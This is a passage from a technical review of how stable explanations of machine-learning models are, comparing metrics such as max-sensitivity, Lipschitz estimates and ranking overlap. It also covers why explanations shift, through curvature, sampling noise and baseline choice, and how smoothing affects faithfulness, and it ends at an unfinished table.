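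Max-sensitivity, from Yeh and colleagues, leaves out the division:

max-sensitivity(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

With the same radius for both measures, max-sensitivity is never more than r × L(x), because no x′ is further than r from x.

The explanation can change sharply between two inputs even when the output stays the same. For example, suppose the function is f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) and the explanation is its gradient, which is (1, 0) where x₁ is larger and (0, 1) where x₂ is larger. The inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) both give an output of 1.00. The inputs are about 0.014 apart and their explanations are about 1.41 apart, so the ratio of explanation distance to input distance is 100.

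The worst case for (1.00, 0.99) is twice as bad, with a ratio close to 200 for an input just across the line x₁ = x₂, where the gradient switches. That line is only about 0.007 away. From (1.00, 0.9999) the ratio would be close to 20,000, and it grows without limit as the starting point nears the line. Max-sensitivity is 1.41 in all these cases, provided the radius reaches across the line.

The local Lipschitz estimate can also grow without bound in ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network built from the function max(0, z). Such a network divides the input space into regions, and its gradient is constant within each region but can jump at the borders. Near such a jump, the estimate divides a change of fixed size by an arbitrarily small distance. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the scores are bounded. Yeh and colleagues also favour it because they can estimate it reliably by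 sampling random nearby points.

Both measures depend on the radius. At (1.00, 0.99), a radius of 0.005 does not reach the line, so both are 0 and the gradient looks perfectly stable. With a radius of 0.01, which reaches the line, max-sensitivity jumps to 1.41.

### The 2018 experiments

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) had already shown that two similar inputs with the same prediction can receive very different explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured the effect across seven methods: LIME, SHAP, saliency maps, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network and divides it among the features. Occlusion covers parts of the input and records how the output changes.

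They set the radius to 0.1 and used an optimisation algorithm to look for the worst nearby input. They limited each search to 200 evaluations, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run. On standard tabular datasets, they applied LIME and SHAP to random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. For COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by categories, they used the finite-sample version on about 600 test records. They also tested a network that reads handwritten digits and a larger one that classifies photographs.

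The best-known example is a photograph of a bull mastiff. The search found an altered copy that a person could barely tell from the original. The network gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7308 for one image and 0.7307 for the other, yet the two saliency maps were very different. The search required too much computation to run on more than a few photographs, so the test proves that such cases exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

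Small changes to the digits significantly affected every method's explanations, LIME's most of all. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that methods based on altered copies of the input are less stable than those based on gradients. The unequal search budgets probably do not explain this, because LIME and SHAP had the shorter searches, which tend to find milder worst cases and so make a method look more stable. Random sampling is a more serious problem, because LIME can give different scores when run twice on the same input, and dividing that difference by a tiny distance produces a large ratio even if changing the input had no effect.

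Rankings also varied with the data in Yeh and colleagues' experiments. On handwritten digits, their attribution that minimises infidelity for removed squares had the lowest max-sensitivity of all the methods, at 0.24, compared with 0.35 for SHAP and 0.56 for the gradient multiplied by the input. On photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, it had the highest, at 1.33, compared with 1.16 for the gradient multiplied by the input.

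### Separating the method from the model

These measures do not show whether an unstable explanation comes from the method or from the model. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, trained a small network on toy data and found altered inputs that kept their class even though their hidden-layer activations resembled those of the other class. A different explanation may well be right for such inputs.

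Their three measures of relative stability all start from the percentage change in the explanation, and divide it by one of the following:

- **Relative input stability:** the percentage change in the input.
- **Relative representation stability:** the percentage change in the activations of a hidden layer.
- **Relative output stability:** the change in the model's raw output scores.

Each measure takes the worst case over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Despite the measures' names, a high value means the explanation is unstable. Suppose a 1% change in the input changes the hidden layer by 40% and the explanation by 50%. Relative input stability is then 50, which suggests a very unstable explanation, but relative representation stability is only 1.25, because the explanation changed about as much as the hidden layer did.

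Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods and a random control on three tabular datasets on credit, bail and income, using 100 test points per dataset and 50 altered copies of each point. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the measures that account for the model, by 12.7% on average.

A percentage change has no finite value when the starting score is zero, as in the max(x₁, x₂) example, where the second feature's score goes from 0 to 1. Relative representation stability also requires access to the network's internals. A good result on it does not help two similar loan applicants who receive different advice, since their problem is the same whether the model or the explanation method caused the difference.

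To measure stability independently of how well a model has learned its task, Kiourti and colleagues take the average distance between the explanation of an image and the explanations of similar generated images. The generated images must have the same predicted class as the original and a similar raw score for that class. They tested the measure on well-trained and badly trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the two networks had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. An older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients, one of the explanation methods, last on the good network and fourth on the bad one, whereas the new measure ranked the methods in the same order on both.

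A consistent ranking of methods is not necessarily correct. The formula does not rescale attributions, so a method that always produces small ones would rank well on any network. Kiourti and colleagues also let the raw class score differ by as much as 5. If the other class scores stay the same, a drop of 5 lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.40, so predictions treated as similar can be quite different.

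### Comparing the top-ranked features

People often read only the first few features in an explanation, and the distance between two full lists of scores can hide a change in those features. In the max(x₁, x₂) example, SHAP with absent features set to zero gives the two features nearly equal scores, and those scores change very little between the two inputs.

| | Gradient | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | (1, 0) | (0.505, 0.495) |
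| Scores at (0.99, 1.00) | (0, 1) | (0.495, 0.505) |
| Distance between explanations | 1.41 | 0.014 |
| Ratio to the distance between inputs | 100 | 1 |
| Top feature stays the same | No | No |

SHAP is 100 times as stable as the gradient by distance, but no better for a user who reads only the top feature.

Several measures compare rankings directly. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked features that two explanations have in common. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list. Rank-biased overlap combines the overlaps of the top one, top two, top three and so on, with more weight on the earliest ranks. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) defines Kendall's rank correlation as the proportion of feature pairs that have the same order in both lists.

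The choice between such measures can decide the result of an experiment. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, replaced words in short texts with similar words to change LIME's explanations of a language classifier while keeping its predicted class. They counted an attack as successful if the similarity between the old and new explanations fell to a set threshold. On one set of Twitter messages, with a threshold of 50%, the success rate was:

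- 0% by a weighted Jaccard index
- 7% by a version of rank-biased overlap
- 88% by the ordinary Jaccard index
- 100% by their version of Kendall's measure

The last figure results largely from a strict definition. Burger and colleagues' formula counts the positions at which the two lists have different words, so one new word near the top can shift every word below it and make those positions count as different too. One of their examples replaces "vomited" with "puked" and "a lot" of heartburn with "lots" in a medical complaint. "Heartburn" remained the top word in the explanation, and the similarity was between 0.5 and 0.9 on most measures, but only 0.10 on this one. Ordinary overlap measures also treat "puked" as a new feature, and Burger and colleagues propose giving partial credit for synonyms.

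Another approach fixes the amount of damage to the explanation and counts the changes needed to cause it. Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, argue that an explanation that one swapped word can overturn is less stable than one that requires several. In their example about dogs and tennis balls, swapping four words reduced the similarity to 26.5%, but swapping "play" for "toy" alone reduced it to 28.9%. A search that found only the four-word version would have made LIME look more stable than it was.

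### Using symmetries of the data

For some models, a researcher can know in advance that a transformation of the input leaves the output unchanged. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, base two measures on this. One of their examples is a network that detects abnormal heartbeats and gives the same answer when the whole recording shifts in time. A saliency map for this network should shift with the signal, a property called equivariance. A list of the most influential training examples should stay the same, which is called invariance.

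For attributions, the equivariance score is the average similarity between the explanation of each transformed input and the original explanation transformed in the same way. Crabbé and van der Schaar use cosine similarity, which compares the relative sizes of the attribution scores and ignores their overall scale. An equivariance score of 1 is perfect. Unlike the earlier measures, this one also applies to large changes in the input, such as reordering every point in a 3D scan, which leaves the object the same.

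Some explanation methods failed in tests on heartbeats, molecules, 3D shapes, text and images, even though the models were exactly symmetric. Gradient SHAP, for example, failed because it replaces features with values from a random baseline that does not share the symmetry. Methods that trace the influence of training examples through the model's error always passed, as Crabbé and van der Schaar had proved they would.

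These results do not hold for models that are only nearly symmetric. In one such image network, the predictions remained almost invariant throughout training, but the gradients lost their equivariance. The approach also needs a known symmetry, so it cannot be used on ordinary tables of data such as loan applications.

### Average instead of worst case

A worst-case search may find inputs that never occur in practice. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* uses an average instead. Its perturbation score, ERI-S, is

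ERI-S(x) = 1 / (1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between φ(x) and φ(x + δ)

Here δ is random noise from a normal distribution. A score of 1 means the explanation never changes, so an explanation that ignores the input scores 1.

Max-sensitivity and the average give quite different results for the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) at (1.00, 0.99). In this table, the size of the change is the radius for max-sensitivity and the standard deviation of the noise in each feature for the average.

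| Size of change | Max-sensitivity | Average change Δ | ERI-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0 | 0.0003 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 1.41 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The worst case jumps from zero to its maximum, while the average rises gradually as more of the noise crosses the line. In the second row, the average is higher than the worst case because normally distributed noise is unbounded and sometimes goes beyond the radius.

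ERI-S always lies between 0 and 1, but its scores do not share a common scale because they depend on the units of the model's output. If a bank reports its model's output as a percentage instead of a probability, every gradient becomes 100 times as large. A Δ of 0.1 becomes 10, and ERI-S falls from 0.91 to 0.09 although nothing of substance has changed. In the paper's experiments, integrated gradients scores 0.99 on CIFAR-10 but about 0.50 on recordings of brain activity, and the paper warns against comparing scores for images with scores for other data. On the brain recordings and two other datasets, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and permutation importance all score 0.50, so the measure barely separates them.

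The paper also reports that its ranking of methods hardly changes across three distance measures (a rank correlation of at least 0.92). All three compare complete lists of scores rather than only the top features, which may explain the apparent conflict with Burger and colleagues' results. The paper's numbers need some caution because it reports a negative average distance in a test of model updates, which is impossible.

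### Recent comparisons

Measures with similar formulas tend to agree. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a benchmark of explanation methods and metrics, found that the local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity produce notably similar rankings of methods. The relative stability measures also resemble each other. Agreement among such measures is weak confirmation because they share the same assumptions. More generally, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of the mathematics, notes that attribution benchmarks often disagree.

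The stability of an explanation can depend as much on the model being explained as on the explanation method, so a single score for a method can hide differences between models. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) computed a stability index for LIME on four types of tree-based model, with higher values meaning more stable explanations. The index ranged from 0.636 for LightGBM to 0.791 for a random forest on a German credit dataset, but only from 0.800 to 0.829 on a dataset of telephone customers.

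Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each method 50 times on the same input. They measured how far down the feature ranking a user can go before the scores overlap too much to tell the features' order. On two of four datasets, SHAP's reliable list was longer than LIME's for every input they tested on a random forest. On a heart disease dataset, SHAP's list was at least as long as LIME's for 74% of inputs, and LIME's was at least as long as SHAP's for 36%, with ties included in both figures. These results support SHAP over LIME for repeatability, but a method that always gives the same explanation for one input can still give a very different explanation for a similar input.

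*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports much larger differences. It tested a new variant of integrated gradients on eleven image models and found it about 47 times as stable as the next-best method on average, and up to four orders of magnitude more stable than ordinary integrated gradients. These ratios clearly rank the methods under the paper's measure, but they don't show whether the remaining instability would matter to a user or whether the next-best method was already stable enough.

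Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola said in 2018 that their stability estimate has "no single 'ideal' value", and used it only to compare methods. Comparing a score with chance can give it more meaning. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, did this for repeated runs of SHAP on the same input. They built reference ranges from randomly generated scores and randomly disturbed rankings, then counted how often two real explanations differed by more than the reference. Explanations could look stable by ordinary distance even when their top features changed substantially. In one credit refusal, two runs shared none of their top three features. Hwang and colleagues add that exceeding the reference does not by itself show practical harm.

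## Why do explanations change when predictions do not?

A prediction is often a single number or label, while an explanation describes how that number or label depends on many features. A model can give two inputs the same prediction but respond differently to small changes in each, and accurate explanations should then differ too. Other changes come from the explanation method, which may rely on random samples or on a reference input that the analyst chooses. Galinkin (2022) points out in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* that a model's owner can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

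### The finding in image networks

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that changes to an image that are too small to see can alter its saliency map. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly and changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 256. The predicted class stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed. They compared the saliency maps before and after these changes for the input gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which scores features by how far they move the network's internal activations from those for a reference image.

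Even after random changes of this size, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods. Changes chosen to disturb the map altered it much more, and in one case moved the map's focus from a truck to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to disturb.

The 30% figure overstates the effect of random noise. A thousand pixels is only about 2% of such an image, and Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The deliberately chosen changes are stronger evidence because they shifted the map in ways a viewer would notice.

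### Curvature

The inputs that give the same output in a network form a surface, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a tiny move along it changes the gradient's direction a lot but leaves the output unchanged. Similarly, a walker who follows a contour line on a hillside stays at the same height, but the uphill direction can change along the way.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, turned this picture into a bound. Let n(p) be the gradient at input p, rescaled to length 1. For two nearby inputs p and q with the same output,

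‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q)

where d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface and λ is the strongest curvature in the area. The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius. A move of 0.01 along a circular contour of radius 1 turns the gradient by about half a degree, but on a contour of radius 0.01 the same move turns it by 57 degrees. Two inputs can also be close in a straight line and far apart along the surface, like the two arms of a hairpin bend, and the bound then permits very different explanations.

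Dombrowski and colleagues tested how far this can go, using 100 images for each of six explanation methods. Barely perceptible changes to an image made its explanation map closely resemble the map of an unrelated image. For example, a photograph of a dog received the explanation map of a cat. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's outputs was around 0.001. The bound covers only the gradient, so the geometry explains the results for the other five methods less completely.

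Having many input features makes the problem worse. Suppose a network adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01, and then applies a curved function. If every pixel increases by 0.001, the sum rises by 0.1, which can be enough to reach a part of the curve with a different slope. Ghorbani and colleagues give this as a reason image explanations are fragile, and they found that explanations were harder to disturb for the small photographs in CIFAR-10 than for those in ImageNet. The same change also moves the prediction in this simple network, but in deeper networks the direction that most affects the explanation can be nearly perpendicular to the one that most affects the prediction.

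ReLU networks are an extreme case, because their surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at corners, where the curvature is infinite. The function max(x₁, x₂) has such a corner wherever x₁ = x₂, so its gradient flips between the inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00).

Smoother activation functions round the corners off. Softplus replaces max(0, z) with log(1 + e^(βz))/β, which approaches the original as β grows. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the curvature of a softplus network is at most β times a constant that depends on its weights, so a smaller β gives a tighter limit on how fast the gradient can turn. Since max(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), the toy function shows the effect directly:

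| Activation | Output at both inputs | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) | Distance between gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 1.003 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 0.65 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 1.06 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.07 |

The output in the last row is 6% too high, so the steadier gradient belongs to a slightly different function.

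### Random sampling

LIME and KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, rely on random samples, so two runs can produce different explanations for the same model and input. Analysts often pick KernelSHAP's background data at random too, which adds to the variation.

Taking more samples reduces the error in the scores, but slowly. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) shows that the variance of one form of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. Errors are most likely to change the ranking of features when their scores are close. If two features have true scores of 0.30 and 0.28, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 24% of runs will put them in the wrong order. Four times as many samples reduce this to 8%, and sixteen times as many to 0.2%.

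Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured the effect on medical data in *S-LIME*. They ran LIME 100 times on one record from a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, using 1,000 altered copies of the record per run. Only three features made the top five every time. The average Jaccard index for the top five was 0.59, and it rose to 0.85 when the number of copies could grow to 10,000. For a network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs, two runs agreed on the most important input in only 37% of comparisons for one patient and 31% for another.

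Explanations of text vary in a similar way. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) compared LIME explanations made with the default 5,000 copies to others made with 1,000 to 7,000. Average similarity was 84% on descriptions of medical symptoms but only 71.5% on film reviews, which are longer and so need more copies. Explanations would probably differ somewhat even between two runs with 5,000 copies each, since every run draws new copies.

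The width of LIME's neighbourhood also matters because it sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance from the original. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) examines the default settings for images, where LIME divides the picture into regions and hides each one with a probability of one half. With 20 regions, a copy that lacks one region has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a typical copy, which lacks ten, has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about one copy in 50,000 lacks fewer than two regions. Nearly all the samples therefore barely affect the fit, and a penalty that pulls every score towards zero dominates it. In one of the paper's examples, two runs with 16,384 copies each had a Jaccard index below 0.4.

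In a wider neighbourhood, more copies affect the result, but LIME also measures something different. For example, if a straight line is fitted to f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) using unlimited samples from a normal distribution around x = 0, there is no sampling error, but the slope still depends on the distribution's width. It is about 10.9 for a standard deviation of 0.0001, 7.1 for 0.001 and 1.0 for 0.01.

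Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, found the same dependence in artificial data whose important features they knew. A decision tree used three features to divide the data into six groups, and within each group three features determined the answer. At its default neighbourhood width, LIME mostly picked the features that divided the groups. In one group where this happened, a neighbourhood ten times narrower recovered the features that mattered locally. According to *Green LIME* (2025), analysts have no agreed way to choose the width.

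SHAP can be just as variable. Hwang and colleagues explained one trained network's predictions on a large credit dataset five times, with 100 background records per run. The top feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between runs. But on two smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs, and Conti and colleagues found SHAP almost perfectly repeatable on two of their datasets. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, some high-confidence predictions still had unstable explanations.

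Fixing the random seed makes LIME repeatable, as *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes. But the choice of seed is arbitrary, and the explanation still contains sampling error, which repeated runs no longer reveal.

### Reference points

Suppose a lender's model adds 2 points for each year of an applicant's age and 5 for each year in their job. An applicant aged 30 with six years in the job scores 90. If the lender instead records age as years since 18 and adds a constant 36 points to compensate, every applicant's score stays the same. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero does not:

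| How the lender records age | Score | Gradient (age, job) | Integrated gradients from zero (age, job) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since birth | 90 | (2, 5) | (60, 30) |
| Years since 18 | 90 | (2, 5) | (24, 30) |

Age is the top feature in the first row, and time in the job is the top feature in the second. The rankings differ because an age value of zero means a newborn in the first row and an 18-year-old in the second, so the two attributions compare the applicant with different people. If the analyst uses an 18-year-old with no time in the job as the baseline for both rows, the attributions are (24, 30) in each.

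Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed this with handwritten digits. One network received pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other the same images with values from −1 to 0. The researchers adjusted the constants in the second network's first layer so that both networks gave identical outputs for every image. The gradient maps were identical too, but multiplying the gradient by the input gave different maps, as did integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gave the same map for both networks when the baseline was a black image.

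A black baseline does not solve the problem in general. When Kindermans and colleagues added a fixed checkered pattern to every image instead of a single number, integrated gradients changed for every baseline they tried. The method uses only the difference between the image and the baseline and the gradients along the path between them, so its results would have stayed the same if they had added the pattern to the baseline too. The instability arises when the data shift and the baseline does not shift in the same way.

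Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a score even when the data stay the same. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) used integrated gradients on an artificial dataset with two features. A baseline inside the range of the data gave only positive scores, while one outside it gave both positive and negative scores. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a zero baseline can be a poor choice because the path from zero to the input may pass through regions with no training data, where nothing has constrained the network's gradients.

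Faithfulness scores may not help an analyst choose a baseline. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) compared a zero baseline with an average one on two physics problems and found no meaningful difference in faithfulness, but it warns that maps from different baselines may be uncorrelated. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) concludes that changing the baseline changes the question an attribution answers, so the attribution has no clear meaning unless the analyst states the baseline.

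### Unfamiliar data

A model may also be applied to data unlike its training data. For example, photographs from a new location can show the same animals against different backgrounds. A network that learned to use both the animal and the background may still identify the animal correctly while relying on something irrelevant.

In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) studied this with wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations, holding out each location in turn. They made saliency maps with Grad-CAM and scored the maps' fidelity.

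| Training method | Familiar locations | Unfamiliar location |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.778 | 0.584 |
| GroupDRO | 0.742 | 0.597 |
| IRM | 0.612 | 0.520 |

Explanations still got worse with GroupDRO and IRM, which are designed to keep predictions accurate when the data shift. With standard training, a scientific consistency score fell from 0.535 to −0.113 on a tabular dataset about urban land.

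Li and colleagues also show individual photographs that the networks classified correctly even though the maps highlighted tree branches. These examples are better evidence than the averages that explanations can degrade while predictions stay correct. The standard network classified only 46.1% of photographs from unfamiliar locations correctly, so the lower averages may partly reflect wrong predictions.

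A map that highlights branches may also be accurate. If covering the branches sharply lowers the network's confidence that the image contains the animal, the network probably did rely on them, and the map shows a fault in the model.

### Telling an unstable method from an erratic model

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the maps for the original and altered photographs differ because the network itself is fragile. In their view, the gradient is correct for both images, so the difference does not show that the explanation methods are broken. When two runs of LIME disagree on one input, the cause must be different, because neither the model nor the input has changed.

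Rerunning an explanation method on an unchanged input directly measures the method's noise. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) ran TreeSHAP, an exact version of SHAP for tree-based models, ten times on the same input and found no variance, compared with 0.007 for KernelSHAP. Where an exact method exists, researchers can use it to remove sampling error when comparing explanations. Hwang and colleagues extended the idea by varying the random seeds for training and explanation separately. Differences between trained models were generally larger on small datasets, and differences between explanation runs were larger on big ones.

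If the explanations for two inputs differ by more than this noise, the researcher can test each one against the model near its own input. The researcher must first choose the size and kind of change to test, because the result depends on both. On the rippled line, the gradients of 11 and −9 correctly predict the effect of a step of 0.0001 from their own points, so both explanations are right and the model is erratic at that scale. Neither predicts the effect of a step of 0.1, so the gradient is the wrong explanation for a user who cares about steps of that size. If two attributions use different baselines, the researcher also has to recompute both from the same baseline and see whether the difference disappears.

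Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, shows how much the rerun check can alter a conclusion. Patel trained a random forest to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before passing it to the unchanged forest. Across six ways of forming the bands, the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. KernelSHAP's score for age changed by 2.4 to 59 times its rerun noise, while LIME's changed by more than its rerun noise in only two of the six cases. Without the reruns, all of LIME's changes could have been mistaken for effects of the age bands.

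Even a change in the explanation that exceeds the noise does not show that KernelSHAP was at fault. Patel proved that using KernelSHAP with age bands is exactly equivalent to explaining the original forest for a person of a slightly different age, with the background ages altered in the same way. The forest may well treat a 38-year-old and a 41-year-old differently even when it puts both in the same income class, and a correct explanation would then have to change.

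## Are stable explanations more faithful?

High stability by itself is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Yeh and colleagues note that a constant explanation always has the best possible max-sensitivity, even if it is nonsense. For example, suppose a bank sends every refused applicant the same letter, which gives low income as the reason. The letter is perfectly stable because no change to an application can change it, but it is false for every applicant the bank refused for another reason.

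A constant attribution can still be correct if the model is linear, because the gradient is then the same at every input. In other models, a feature's effect depends on the input, so a faithful explanation has to vary, though it is hard to decide how much.

Too much variation in explanations between nearby inputs can be a sign of unfaithfulness. In the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂), the gradient flips from (1, 0) at (1.00, 0.99) to (0, 1) at (0.99, 1.00). If x₁ falls by 0.5, the gradient predicts that the output will fall by 0.5 from the first point and stay the same from the second. The actual falls are 0.01 and 0. The predictions differ by 0.5 but the actual falls differ by only 0.01, so at least one prediction must be wrong by at least half of the 0.49 mismatch, or 0.245.

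Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that if an explanation varies much more between neighbouring inputs than the model's output does, its infidelity must be high for at least one of those inputs. But infidelity also depends on how much the input is changed. If x₁ falls by only 0.001, the gradient predicts the result exactly at both inputs, although it is just as unstable as before.

### Should an erratic model have erratic explanations?

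Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether we should expect robust explanations of a model that is not robust. They imagine an image classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, which matters for some images but not others. An attribution that includes the noisy pixels will vary a lot between similar images, while one that leaves them out will be steadier but incomplete.

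They doubt that there is an absolute answer and suggest that it depends on the purpose of the explanation. An engineer debugging the classifier needs to trace an output back to everything that influenced it, including the noise. A scientist studying the phenomenon behind the data needs the features that the model uses consistently for similar inputs. They argue that the scientist may even need an explanation that is more robust than the model.

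In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) divide the uses of saliency maps in the same way. They think finding the cause of a misclassification requires fidelity, while discovery requires stability. One of their examples of discovery is a study that used saliency maps to find which region of an eye photograph is related to anaemia.

This answer changes what the explanation is about. If the background changed the prediction for one photograph, a map that omits the background is not faithful to that prediction, though it may still be faithful to how the model usually treats similar photographs. The engineer and the scientist need different facts about the same model, so a method that serves the scientist well can look unfaithful when the engineer tests it.

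### Averaging the gradient

SmoothGrad is a common way to make an explanation steadier. Galinkin describes it as an extension of other gradient-based methods, not a method of its own, and lists two problems that it addresses. The derivative may fluctuate from point to point, as on the rippled line, and a feature with a strong overall effect may have only a small derivative at the input itself. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients:

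SmoothGrad(x) = E[∇f(x + z)]

Here z is noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each feature, and E is the average over that noise. In practice, a computer estimates the average from a sample of noisy copies.

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of f over noisy copies of the input x. This gives the same result as averaging the outputs of f over those copies and then taking the gradient, so SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of a different model, one that outputs that average. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) analyse smoothing this way in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They argue that it explains a substitute for the original network, and they define and measure the resulting "explanation gap".

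For max(x₁, x₂), the gradient at each noisy copy is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on which feature is larger. With σ = 0.1, x₁ is larger in about 53% of copies of (1.00, 0.99), so SmoothGrad gives (0.53, 0.47). At (0.99, 1.00) it gives (0.47, 0.53). Smoothing reduces the distance between the two explanations from 1.41 to 0.08, and the ratio of that distance to the distance between the inputs from 100 to about 5.6. The averaged model outputs about 1.05 at these inputs, compared with 1.00 for the original model.

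The effect on faithfulness depends on the change that the explanation has to predict:

| Change from (1.00, 0.99) | Actual change in output | Gradient's prediction | SmoothGrad's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ rises by 0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.005 |
| x₁ falls by 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 | −0.26 |
| x₂ rises by 0.5 | +0.49 | 0 | +0.24 |
| Both fall by 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

For the small rise, the gradient is exact and SmoothGrad predicts only about half of the true change. For the large fall in x₁, the gradient's error is nearly twice SmoothGrad's. The gradient also misses the large effect of raising x₂, while SmoothGrad predicts about half of it.

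Infidelity, the average squared error of such predictions, follows the same pattern. If the four possible changes, a rise or fall of 0.5 in either feature, are equally likely, the infidelity is 0.12 for the gradient and 0.06 for SmoothGrad. If the changes are only 0.01, the gradient's infidelity is 0, so smoothing can only increase it.

Too much noise also harms predictions of large changes. At the input (3, 0), the output depends only on x₁ until x₂ rises by 3. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 correctly gives (1, 0) there, but with σ = 10 it gives (0.58, 0.42). As σ grows further, the explanation approaches (0.5, 0.5) at every input, which is again a constant explanation.

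### When smoothing improves both properties

Yeh and colleagues showed that stability and faithfulness can improve together. Their toy example is a function whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow bands. At (20, 11.9), the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that the second feature is irrelevant. But raising that feature to 15.9 raises the output to 18. SmoothGrad with very wide noise gives about (0.5, 0.5) at every input, which correctly predicts the increase of 2. Heavy smoothing works here because the function is close to linear over long distances.

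They also proved two theorems about SmoothGrad and other kinds of local averaging. One, on stability, is that the max-sensitivity of the smoothed explanation at x is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation at the inputs around x. This holds for any model, but because the bound is an average, smoothing can still make the explanation less stable at an individual input.

Smoothing the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) can lower or raise its max-sensitivity, depending on the point, because averaging replaces one large jump with a gradual change over a wider area. With a radius of 0.01 and σ = 0.1, smoothing lowers the max-sensitivity at (1.00, 0.99) from 1.41 to about 0.06. At (1.00, 0.90), the radius does not reach the line where the gradient switches, so the plain gradient has a max-sensitivity of 0 and smoothing raises it to about 0.05.

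The theorem on faithfulness has more conditions:

infidelity of the smoothed explanation at x ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the original explanation around x

C₁ is small if the model's response to a perturbation varies little between neighbouring inputs, relative to the neighbouring explanations' errors in predicting that response. C₂ is never more than 1, and is small if the neighbouring explanations make errors in opposite directions, which cancel when averaged. With C₁ = 0.01 and C₂ = 0.5, for example, the smoothed explanation's infidelity is at most 62.5% of the average infidelity of the explanations around x.

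If the errors do not cancel, C₂ is close to 1 and the theorem guarantees no improvement. Yeh and colleagues give the condition C₁ ≤ 1/√2, which is too weak because the bound is positive only when C₁ is below 1/4. The theorem therefore covers a favourable case, in which a steady model has a jumpy explanation whose errors partly cancel, and does not show that smoothing usually helps.

In their experiments, smoothing helped or at least did no harm. The table gives some of their averages over 50 images per dataset. Lower is better for both measures, but the infidelity scores can't be compared between datasets.

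| Data | Attribution | Max-sensitivity, plain | Max-sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, plain | Infidelity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
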